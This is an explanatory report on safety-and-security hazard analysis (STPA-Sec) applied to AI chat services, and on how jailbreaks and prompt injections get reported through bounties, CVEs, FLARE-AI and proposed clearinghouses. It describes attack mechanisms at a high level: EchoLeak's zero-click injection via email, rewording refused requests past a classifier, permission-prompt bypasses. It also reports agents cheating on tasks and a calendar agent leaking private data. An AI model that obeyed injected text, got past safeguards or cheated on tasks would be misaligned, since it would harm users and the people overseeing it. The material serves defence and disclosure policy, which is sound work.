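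In 2005, before the security extension existed, analysts applied STPA to the real missile defence system to look for paths to an inadvertent launch. According to Leveson, two people who did not know the system spent five months on this and found so many paths that deployment was delayed by six months. In one, an operator entered a legitimate but unanticipated instruction just as the radars detected something harmless, and the software could then enable firing at it. In others, the system could mistake simulator data for real data, which an intruder might also cause on purpose. Pereira, Lee and Howard, who describe a safety assessment of the system, note that its parts already had their own active safety programmes and that the added risk came from joining them together.

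Leveson also applies the method to Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The loss was the damage to the equipment, the hazard was a centrifuge spinning too fast, and the constraint is that centrifuges must never exceed their maximum speed. The unsafe control action was a command to speed up when they were already at the maximum. A controller might give that command because its process model shows too low a speed, an error that either a broken sensor or an intruder could cause. Leveson suggests a mechanical limiter or an analogue speed gauge, which would help in both cases. The pressure relief valves that Jeffries and colleagues recommended after the Triton attack work on the same principle.

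### A worked example: a chat model

The following example is invented. A company offers a chat model to the public. A classifier checks each draft answer before the user sees it, an enforcement team can suspend accounts, and a reports team receives jailbreak reports from outsiders. The analysis covers only questions about hacking, and the company wants to prevent two losses:

- **L1:** Someone suffers serious damage from a computer attack that the model helped to carry out.
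- **L2:** Someone suffers serious damage from a computer attack that defenders could have stopped with help the model withheld.

The analysts identify two hazards that could lead to them:

- **H1:** The service gives working attack code to a user whom the company has not vetted, which can lead to L1.
- **H2:** The service withholds defensive help from a user who is protecting a system, which can lead to L2.

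A hazard does not always end in a loss. The attack code may never be used, and the defender may find help elsewhere. The company has little control over either, so the analysts assume the worst conditions and concentrate on the hazards.

The conversation is at the bottom of the control structure. The chat model controls it by answering or refusing, and the classifier controls it by releasing or blocking draft answers. The classifier's feedback is the text of the conversation, and its process model is little more than an estimate of how dangerous the draft is. Above the classifier, the enforcement team suspends and restores accounts and grants vetted status, using appeals from users and logs of blocked answers as feedback. The reports team directs engineers to retrain the classifier and tells people who report jailbreaks when they may publish. Its feedback is their reports and the retrained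 classifier's test results. The two teams also need a link to each other so that the enforcement team can search the logs for accounts that have already used a newly reported jailbreak.

All four types of unsafe control action can occur in this structure:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Required action missing | The classifier does not block a draft that contains working attack code for an unvetted user | H1 |
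| Harmful action given | The classifier blocks an answer that tells a hospital's engineer how to close a flaw that intruders are using | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The reports team lets someone publish a jailbreak before engineers have installed the retrained classifier | H1 |
| Too long or too short | The enforcement team keeps the engineer's account suspended after learning that the alarm was false | H2 |

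The classifier can fail to block attack code by accident or because someone attacks it. In an accidental scenario, a student mixes slang and two languages when asking for help with a course exercise. The classifier's training examples included nothing similar, so it rates the draft as harmless. The student doesn't understand the code but runs it on the college network, and the network goes down. In an adversarial scenario, a criminal keeps rewording a refused request until the classifier makes the same mistake.

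The process model is wrong in the same way in both scenarios, so the analysts can derive the same constraint from each. If an unvetted user asks about hacking in wording unlike anything in the classifier's tests, the service must hold the answer until a second check clears it.

Accidents and attacks need different tests, however. To estimate how often people like the student receive attack code by accident, the company can have experts grade a random sample of released answers. If the experts find three bad answers in 10,000, and the service releases a million answers about hacking each month, the company should expect about 300 of those to be bad. This figure does not cover the criminal, so the company also needs red-teamers to look for wording that gets past both checks.

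The two cases also need different monitoring. Regular sampling would show that students had begun to write in a way the classifier handles badly. It would probably miss one determined criminal, whose repeated attempts are easier to spot in the account logs. The enforcement team would also want to treat the students and the criminal differently.

The shared constraint also leaves open how to build the second check. A second classifier trained on more slang might be enough for the student, but the criminal could keep rewording the request until both classifiers let an answer through, much as Eve could get past Alice's checksum. So Leveson's claim about intent holds when engineers write the requirement, but is much weaker when they decide how to meet it.

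The hospital engineer is the reason for including L2. If the company had listed only L1, it could have satisfied every constraint by refusing to discuss hacking at all. A wrongful block can also be an accident or an attack. The engineer might set off the classifier by pasting in some of the intruders' code, or the intruders might report the engineer's account for abuse to get it suspended. The new constraint increases this risk, because an engineer typing in a hurry may well use odd wording, and the second check takes time.

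Pereira, Hirata and colleagues, in *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, resolve a similar conflict for a bank's revolving door. They write every constraint in four parts so that a program can compare them: who acts, whether they must or must not, what the action is, and in what circumstances. The program picked out a conflicting pair from twelve safety constraints and ten security constraints. The safety constraint required the guard to unlock the door in an emergency, and the security constraint forbade it. The guard often can't tell whether an emergency is a fire, a robbery or both, so Pereira and colleagues rewrote the constraints to treat the door's two lanes separately, blocking the entry lane and leaving the exit lane under the guard's control.

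The company could similarly give vetted defenders a separate route, where the classifier blocks less and a person reviews any block within minutes. It would have to vet the hospital's engineers in advance, because they would have little time to apply during an intrusion.

### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that the control structure leaves out technical details that attackers use. The diagram of the chat service shows that a classifier blocks answers, but not which server it runs on or who can log in to that server. Friedberg and colleagues responded in 2017 with STPA-SafeSec. As Yu et al. describe it, this method combines STPA and STPA-Sec, adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure onto real components. Pereira and colleagues add that it lists cyberattacks on the components' integrity and availability, and that analysts can then examine the effects of these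 attacks.

The original method lets engineers draw an abstract diagram before they have a detailed design, when changes are still easy to make, and refine it later. This is a good reason to begin with the diagram, but a company whose service is already running has the technical details and ought to use them.

Confidentiality is a harder problem for STPA-Sec, because an eavesdropper need not disturb the control loop. Yu et al. give the example of a car that receives software updates. Analysts using STPA-Sec would ask whether the car might accept an illegitimate request or lose a valid response, but they could easily overlook someone who only copies the data in transit. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several limitations of STPA-Sec found in an analysis of a hybrid car's battery management system. According to Yu et al., the method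 lacked guidance on deliberate causes and omitted data exchanges that are not directly part of process control.

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, tested possible remedies on a three-metre model of an autonomous ship. After analysing the model with STPA and STPA-Sec, they added five other techniques in turn. A data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters, travels and is stored, revealed five more threats, mostly from missing encryption. Misuse cases, which describe what a malicious user might try to do, revealed two. Attack trees and a business-process diagram each revealed one, and a technique for modelling social relations revealed none.

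Torkildson and colleagues also found more safety risks when they did the security analysis first, because it brought in connections, such as the mobile network, that the control diagram had left out. They therefore recommend analysing security both before and after safety. But the same group was analysing the same boat again, so part of the improvement may have come from the second look.

STPA-Sec can still find some confidentiality problems. Yu et al. analysed a digital car key with STPA-Sec and with their own data-flow version, STPA-DFSec. They had already listed leaks of sensitive information as a vulnerability, and with STPA-Sec they identified a case in which a phone registers correctly but exposes the owner's password. With STPA-DFSec they broke such problems down further. For example, they divided malicious changes to the phone's software into three scenarios: skipped encryption, a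 forged key and an altered algorithm.

The chat company has a similar gap. Its control structure includes jailbreak reports as feedback to the reports team, but the diagram doesn't prompt an analyst to ask who else can read them. The team's inbox contains working jailbreaks, and a thief who copied them could cause H1 without tampering with the classifier. A data-flow diagram would make this risk much easier to notice.

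STPA-Sec also gives analysts an unranked list of scenarios. Yu et al. consider this a limitation of STPA-based methods in general, since designers cannot fix everything and need to know where to start. Leveson replies that the goal is to design and operate a safe system, not to predict how likely a loss is, and gives reasons to distrust such predictions. Models of the Boeing 787 predicted that a battery would overheat once in ten million flight hours, but two overheated within two weeks in 2013.

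The reply is a good reason not to trust a precise number, but it does not help the chat company decide whether its engineers should work first on the second check or on faster appeals. They will have to rank the scenarios somehow, and colleagues can at least challenge a written estimate with a wide margin of error. In her slides, Leveson herself proposes using STPA to improve the likelihood estimates in a conventional risk matrix, so the two approaches are compatible.

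Finally, little comparative evidence supports the security extension. Leveson says hundreds of evaluations have compared STPA with traditional methods and all of them found STPA better. In one, the US-based Electric Power Research Institute gave several teams the design of a nuclear plant's safety system. Expert teams used the traditional methods, and two students spent two weeks on STPA. Only the students found the scenario that had already caused a serious event at a plant with that design.

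This is impressive, but the report comes from the method's inventor and is about STPA, not STPA-Sec. Pereira and colleagues describe STPA-Sec as very recent, with little documentation or history of use. They also object that it does not specify how safety and security teams should share information to detect conflicts, the kind of cooperation missing at Petro Rabigh. In 2021, Yu et al. listed applications to a gas turbine, a space system, drones and autonomous mining. These mostly show that engineers can use the method, not that it finds more than the alternatives do.

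### From industrial plants to AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three kinds of AI system: a simple statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a model that learned to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The four steps of STPA still applied, with adaptations that they set out in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

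Rismani and colleagues widened the list of losses to include privacy, creativity and diversity, and found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis alarm is meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alarm in effect controls them. They also added causal scenarios in which a system's abilities outgrow its safeguards after retraining, an update or a new use. Conventional STPA does not usually consider this because most machines have fixed abilities. If the chat company releases a more capable model, the classifier's test results can become out of date even if nobody has changed the classifier.

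In the image-generator case, one unsafe control action was setting the safety filter's threshold badly. A poor threshold can let through too many harmful images or block too much legitimate use, the two dangers in H1 and H2. One possible organisational cause was that the analyst responsible for safety requirements did not have time to review the data before launch.

PHASE's three cases cannot represent all AI systems, and none involved an agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions with software tools. The results also depend on the analysts' values and on what they choose to include, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts do the work and comparing their lists.

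Researchers have since extended STPA to newer systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns the problem of growing abilities into a constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers do safety analyses. The controllers in that study include the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call.

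*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a joint analysis of accidents and attacks. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues to tell them why. No attacker is involved, but a deliberate attack could cause the same kind of leak.

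Doshi and colleagues point out that a second language model checking outgoing emails might miss a sensitive detail or block a harmless message. They use STPA to derive two requirements: emails must contain no private information without the user's authorisation, and attendees must hear promptly when an event changes. They then translate these into rules about data flows and the order of actions. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "private", and software outside the agent checks every action against the rules before it happens. The software forbids the action, allows it or asks the user, and it can also require a further action, such as notifying the attendees.

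Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model of the system, using a program that searches every sequence of actions up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found ways for private data to leak, but with them it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. They had not yet built software that enforces the rules on a working agent, but their approach shows how to add data-flow analysis, which STPA-Sec lacks, to an analysis of losses.

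They limit the approach to agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. The chat company would have the same difficulty. A calendar can mark an appointment as private before the agent reads it, but an answer about hacking has no such label, so the company would still have to rely on a classifier to judge whether the answer was dangerous.

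## Bug bounties and vulnerability numbers: where a report goes

The invented chat company had a team that received jailbreak reports from outsiders and told them when they could publish. Real developers mostly built their reporting systems for security flaws. Someone who finds a way to steal data from an AI product can report it to the company's security team, and may be paid if the company has a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws within its stated scope. The flaw may then receive a CVE, a public number that identifies a known vulnerability in a product. Someone who finds a jailbreak may have only an email address or a feedback button. The following two reports, the first real and the second invented, show the difference.

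### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a number

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot answers an employee's questions using emails, files and chats that the employee can open. An outside attacker could send the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could follow the instructions and send confidential material to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) described this as the first flaw of its kind in a major AI application.

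According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs built a working demonstration of the flaw in January and reported it privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Microsoft had started repairs by April and installed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft published an advisory and Aim Labs published its research. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

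The flaw became CVE-2025-32711. The CVE programme authorises many organisations to assign numbers, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists Microsoft itself as the assigner. The entry also has a tag for services that run only on the vendor's servers. CVE numbers help customers check whether they have installed a fix, but here the number served mainly as a public record that the flaw had existed.

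EchoLeak suited this process because it resembled the attacks security teams already knew. The attacker was an outsider, the victim had an account, and the data was meant to stay inside the company. It is a security failure by the intent, direction and property tests, like the email that made an assistant forward its owner's sales figures. Ravia adds that the attack combined an AI flaw with traditional ones, such as a gap in the rules about which outside sites Copilot's web page could contact, which an engineer could have fixed without knowing anything about language models. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as command injection, a category much older than chatbots.

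### What the severity score counts

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical). Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the US National Vulnerability Database's rating as 7.5 (high). Both ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which adds a score for how easy an attack is and a score for how much damage it does.

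The database's score is simple to reproduce. In version 3.1 of the system, the damage from an attack that stays within one component is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss and 0 for none. The database counted a high loss of confidentiality and no other loss, which gives 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. The attack also got the maximum score for ease of exploitation, about 3.9, because it worked over a network without special conditions, an account or any help from the victim. The total rounds up to 7.5. People can disagree about the losses even in a well-documented case like this one. Ravia thought the attack completely compromised the integrity of Copilot's data.

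A jailbreak fits the formula badly. In the earlier poison example, no data leaks, no stored record changes and the service keeps running, so *C*, *I* and *A* are all 0 and the CVSS score is 0. A scorer who agreed with Qi and colleagues that refusing is one of the system's functions could instead rate the loss of integrity as high. The jailbreak would then score 7.5, the same as EchoLeak, if it required no account. But a prompt that made the chatbot swear could also score 7.5, because the basic formula has no term for injury to people outside the system. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks starts instead from what the attacker gains.

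### A jailbreak without a victim account

For the second report, suppose a researcher finds a wording that gets chat models from several companies to answer detailed questions about making chemical weapons. The researcher used only their own accounts and saw nobody else's data. They want the companies to fix the problem and don't want to post the wording online. Where they can report the problem depends on the company.

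OpenAI's first bounty programme, in 2023, excluded the content of model answers. In March 2026 the company opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It covers injections in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent at least half the time. A flaw like EchoLeak in one of OpenAI's agents would probably qualify, so OpenAI could label as a safety problem the same kind of attack that Microsoft labels as a security problem. The label matters less at OpenAI because its safety and security bounty teams both triage submissions and can pass them to each other.

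The chemical-weapons jailbreak would not qualify because OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme. OpenAI does run occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply to join them. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The user-harm condition fits jailbreaks poorly, since the user is the attacker and the person at risk is someone else.

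The 50 per cent rule makes triage practical. If an attack works half the time, five attempts will reproduce it at least once about 97 per cent of the time. The rule is a poor measure of danger, though. An injection that works once in ten attempts would not meet the threshold, yet an attacker who sent it to 1,000 employees could expect about 100 successes.

Anthropic has several routes for reporting jailbreaks, and the right one depends on the jailbreak's subject. Under the May 2026 rules, its security bounty covers infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email those separately, with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different address for these reports.

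Anthropic also pays for some jailbreaks. In 2024 it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area, and defined "universal" as getting the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions (Anthropic, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, 2024). The flaw had to be repeatable, so a model that produced credit card information once, in a way nobody could repeat, would not count, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and then moved the participants to a new invite-only programme (Anthropic, 2025).

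Cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking, have a separate reporting channel. In July 2026 Anthropic invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The researcher with the chemical-weapons jailbreak cannot use this channel because it accepts only cyber jailbreaks.

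Google draws the line by who is affected. In a 2023 table, it accepted prompt injections that change a victim's account but excluded jailbreaks "in your own session", which it referred to a separate channel for content problems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that Google still directs content violations elsewhere. In the 2023 table, Google also accepted attacks that reliably cause a "misclassification in a security control" that someone could abuse. A jailbreak that gets a dangerous answer past a classifier is very similar, but whether it qualified would depend on whether Google called the classifier a security control or a content filter.

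Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's separate channel. They could mark an answer with a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but they received no acknowledgement and could not follow what happened next. They could also use a legal form to explain why an answer was unlawful, but it came with no promise of action. Neither option had a place to describe the technique that had produced the answer, which is what the developer most needs to know about a universal jailbreak.

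Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. SpaceXAI tells people to email model problems to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

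Microsoft's security centre handled EchoLeak promptly. But Copilot then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, as Ravia notes, so a researcher outside both companies could not easily tell whether a jailbreak exploited a weakness in Microsoft's instructions and filters or in OpenAI's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, among developers of the most advanced models, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

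| Developer | Route for the chemical-weapons jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A private campaign, if one covers the subject and accepts the researcher | A reward is possible; an NDA covers the findings |
| Anthropic | An invite-only bounty, or email | The bounty offered up to $25,000 in 2025; an NDA covers the findings |
| Google | Feedback inside the product | No reward or promise of action |
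| Meta | None in its bounty programme | None |
| Microsoft | None that Barton-Cooper and Gleave count as concrete | None |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Outside the bounty programme |

### Silence, secrecy and self-graded reports

Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers including OpenAI. Both have found universal jailbreaks and tried to report them, so they know the reporting system well. Researchers like them would also gain payment and credit if it changed.

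Their first complaint is that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak. They add that a researcher who stays outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak safely. This is a little too strong for Anthropic, whose policies invite such reports by email. But the email route lacks much of what Anthropic promises people who report security flaws, such as an acknowledgement within three business days. Anthropic also promises not to sue researchers who follow its security policy, but that policy excludes jailbreak testing, so testers cannot be sure the promise protects them. Asking a model for prohibited material may itself break the developer's terms of use.

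The second complaint is about the NDAs. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty cannot tell outsiders about any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed, without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a jailbreak works on two companies' models, a researcher who has signed one company's NDA may be unable to tell the other company or a government about it. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

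There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because publishing a working recipe for a chemical weapon would be dangerous even after the developer had blocked the jailbreak that produced it. Publishing the details of a software flaw does little harm to customers who already have the fix. This difference could partly explain why Anthropic is more open about hacking than about CBRN weapons, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute that to government pressure over Fable 5. The danger is a reason to hide the recipe and the exact prompts, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should stay silent about the existence of a jailbreak that the developer has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an agreement that would keep outputs and full prompts secret but allow a general description after a fix or a set period.

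Even Anthropic's more open policy for security flaws sets no deadline. It supports researchers' right to publish and lets them report similar flaws to other companies, but asks them to wait for written confirmation before disclosing a flaw. A researcher whose report stalled would have to wait or break the policy.

Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by rules they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a company which advertises its model's resistance to attack has an incentive to play down a successful attack. FAR.AI's experience gives this some support, since developers listened to its findings but contested their severity and decided alone when to update their safeguards. But disagreement over severity can be honest, and companies do not always play down their flaws. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a flaw in its own product, a higher severity score than the US database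 did. Outsiders can compare the two scores because the scoring system is public, which let the database calculate its own. A published rubric for jailbreaks would allow the same check, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

Finally, they suspect that fear of liability discourages developers from answering. A written record of a known danger could help an injured person prove negligence, and legal scholars had warned by 2024 that this might deter companies from documenting risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI, a position OpenAI later retreated from. This is good evidence that developers worry about liability, but it only weakly supports the claim that they ignore reports because of it. Staff may simply be too busy to answer,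 as Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly concede. Ignoring a report is also legally risky, because the researcher keeps a dated copy of the warning.

### Does a jailbreak have a fix?

Developers have a better argument for their exclusions. A bounty programme works most easily with discrete bugs, where an engineer can reproduce the bug, add a missing check, confirm that the attack no longer works and close the case. A jailbreak exploits tendencies that a model has learned from a great deal of text, and blocking one wording may leave many others. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and OpenAI's phrase about discrete remediation steps suggests a similar view.

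The number of known jailbreaks gives this argument some support. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, said it already held 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 when one made headlines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple public techniques. A developer that paid separately for every variant could spend a lot and still have more to pay for.

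However, security flaws are often less discrete than the argument assumes. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and Ravia traced it to design flaws that other AI applications share. Microsoft stopped this particular attack without solving prompt injection, so the report was still useful, and the lack of a general fix was no reason to refuse it.

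Anthropic's security bounty already has rules for such cases. In May 2026 the company was working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompt that Claude Code, its programming tool, shows before running a command. It still welcomed reports of new bypasses, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the general fix would cover them. It also pays only one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same cause. Both rules would suit jailbreaks. Developers would have to decide when two jailbreaks have the same cause, which is harder for a language model than for ordinary code, but they already face that question whenever they retrain a classifier.

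Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that repairs must take a long time, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This is probably true of jailbreaks similar to a known one, but it is less reassuring about a technique that looks different to the classifier, as the adversarial scenarios in the STPA-Sec example suggested. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to "take a long time to patch". Its draft scale treats this as a possible reason to rate them as more severe, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them out of a reporting system.

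Stronger safeguards also make universal jailbreaks rarer and reports of them easier to handle. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a February 2025 challenge with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams won a total of $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with one that the organisers called borderline. A company can carefully examine four successful entries, but not every complaint about a chatbot's language.

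A report can also help before a fix exists, because the developer can search its logs for accounts that have used the technique. So the developers' argument justifies refusing to pay for jailbreaks that produce only rude answers or information any search engine would find, and perhaps limiting rewards to severe jailbreaks, but it doesn't justify leaving people who find severe ones without a dependable place to report them.

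### How CERT/CC coordinates disclosure

Security researchers faced a similar problem when one software flaw affected products from many companies. Since 1988 they have been able to report such flaws to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC acts as an intermediary, so the person who found the flaw does not have to identify and persuade every company alone.

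The centre receives reports through an online platform called VINCE. Its experts review each report and, if they think it is justified, contact the affected companies privately. Everyone then observes an embargo while the companies prepare fixes, usually for a few months under the older norms. Afterwards the centre can publish a vulnerability note and the finder can publish the research. Companies can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely, which some bounty agreements allow.

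Jailbreaks cause two problems for this procedure. First, the companies may finish their fixes at different times, and publishing after the first fix would expose those still working. Second, some developers release models for anyone to download. They can fix the next version but not the copies already on other people's computers, so an embargo that lasted until every vulnerable copy was gone would never end. The coordinator would have to set a date and publish less detail than it would for a software bug.

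### What FLARE-AI adds

On 1 July 2026, researchers from several universities and other organisations released FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. Longpre and colleagues designed it after surveying the 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The survey shows why reporters struggle. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

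FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so the reporter does not have to decide whether it concerns safety or security. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two determine which further questions appear and where the report should go. The third is included because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. In those cases, the tool directs reporters to the proper authorities without accepting the material.

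The second question avoids much of the trouble with the intent test because it is about what someone could do with the flaw. The answer would be yes for both the poisoner and the novelist, and an engineer can give it without knowing what either wanted.

The form requires six fields, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the file. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, which matters because a collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. CERT/CC is one possible recipient. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says that reporters usually examine one model, whereas CERT/CC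 can check whether other companies' products share the weakness.

So far, FLARE-AI is mostly a promising design. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) calls it a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations, and Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It also cannot make a developer act. If Barton-Cooper had sent his jailbreak to SpaceXAI through FLARE-AI, the company could still have ignored it, though other organisations would have had copies.

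### Can a jailbreak have a CVE number?

The CVE programme accepts some flaws in model behaviour. EchoLeak, which depended on Copilot obeying text that it should have treated only as information, received a CVE number. McIlvenny says that CERT/CC can also issue numbers for flaws that arrive through FLARE-AI. It is less clear whether a jailbreak qualifies if it only produces dangerous text. Longpre and colleagues associate CVE with traditional security vulnerabilities and send AI-specific flaws to AVID, a separate database. In practice, a jailbreak has a good case for a CVE number when it also exposes data or lets someone act without permission, and a doubtful one otherwise.

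The decision may also fall to a company with a stake in the outcome. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak's number itself, and a company that numbers flaws in its own products must first decide whether a report describes a vulnerability. A company that regards jailbreaks as content problems is unlikely to number them. The chemical-weapons jailbreak works on several companies' models. CVE entries are tied to products, so the coordinator would need either a separate number for each model or an agreement that the models share one underlying flaw, though possibly nobody knows whether they do.

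### A shared clearinghouse

Several groups have proposed a single organisation to deal with such questions. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard reports to everyone affected. Carnegie Mellon reports that recent US federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, although, judging by its name, it may not cover chemical weapons.

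Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse with more duties. It would check who submitters are, accept reports all year and grade them by one public standard, with outside specialists judging whether a dangerous answer was correct. It would tell the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, set an embargo and help developers share data for training classifiers. After the embargo, it would credit the finder, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information, but the public cannot see how much they use it.

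The scheme would help the researcher in the invented case, who could send one report without guessing whether each company regarded it as safety or security. But developers would fund the organisation that graded their failures, and that funding could undermine the grading. Published counts would also need careful reading, since a model that many people test will produce more reports than one that few people test. Unlike FLARE-AI, a clearinghouse that graded submissions would have to keep working jailbreaks for several companies' models in one place, at least until the repairs were finished, so its computers would need better protection than any single developer's inbox.

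## The FAR.AI leaderboard of 2026: testing by failure rate or by cost to an attacker

Counts of reported jailbreaks partly reflect how many people have tried, so a fair comparison of models requires running the same tests on each. A tester can measure how often a model fails on a fixed set of prompts, as safety engineers usually would, or estimate how much a determined attacker would have to spend to succeed even once, which is closer to how security engineers think. Safety integrity levels and security levels for industrial plants differ in much the same way. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, took the second approach and published a leaderboard that estimates the cost in dollars of jailbreaking four leading models.

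### Tests that report a failure rate

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of results from 17 benchmarks. It launched on 1 December 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards hold when someone uses jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Their score is the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. A third benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, with no attacker involved.

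| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers do not train on them. It collects new attacks through public competitions, which it relaunched in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the competition of 16 to 27 November, participants attacked 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

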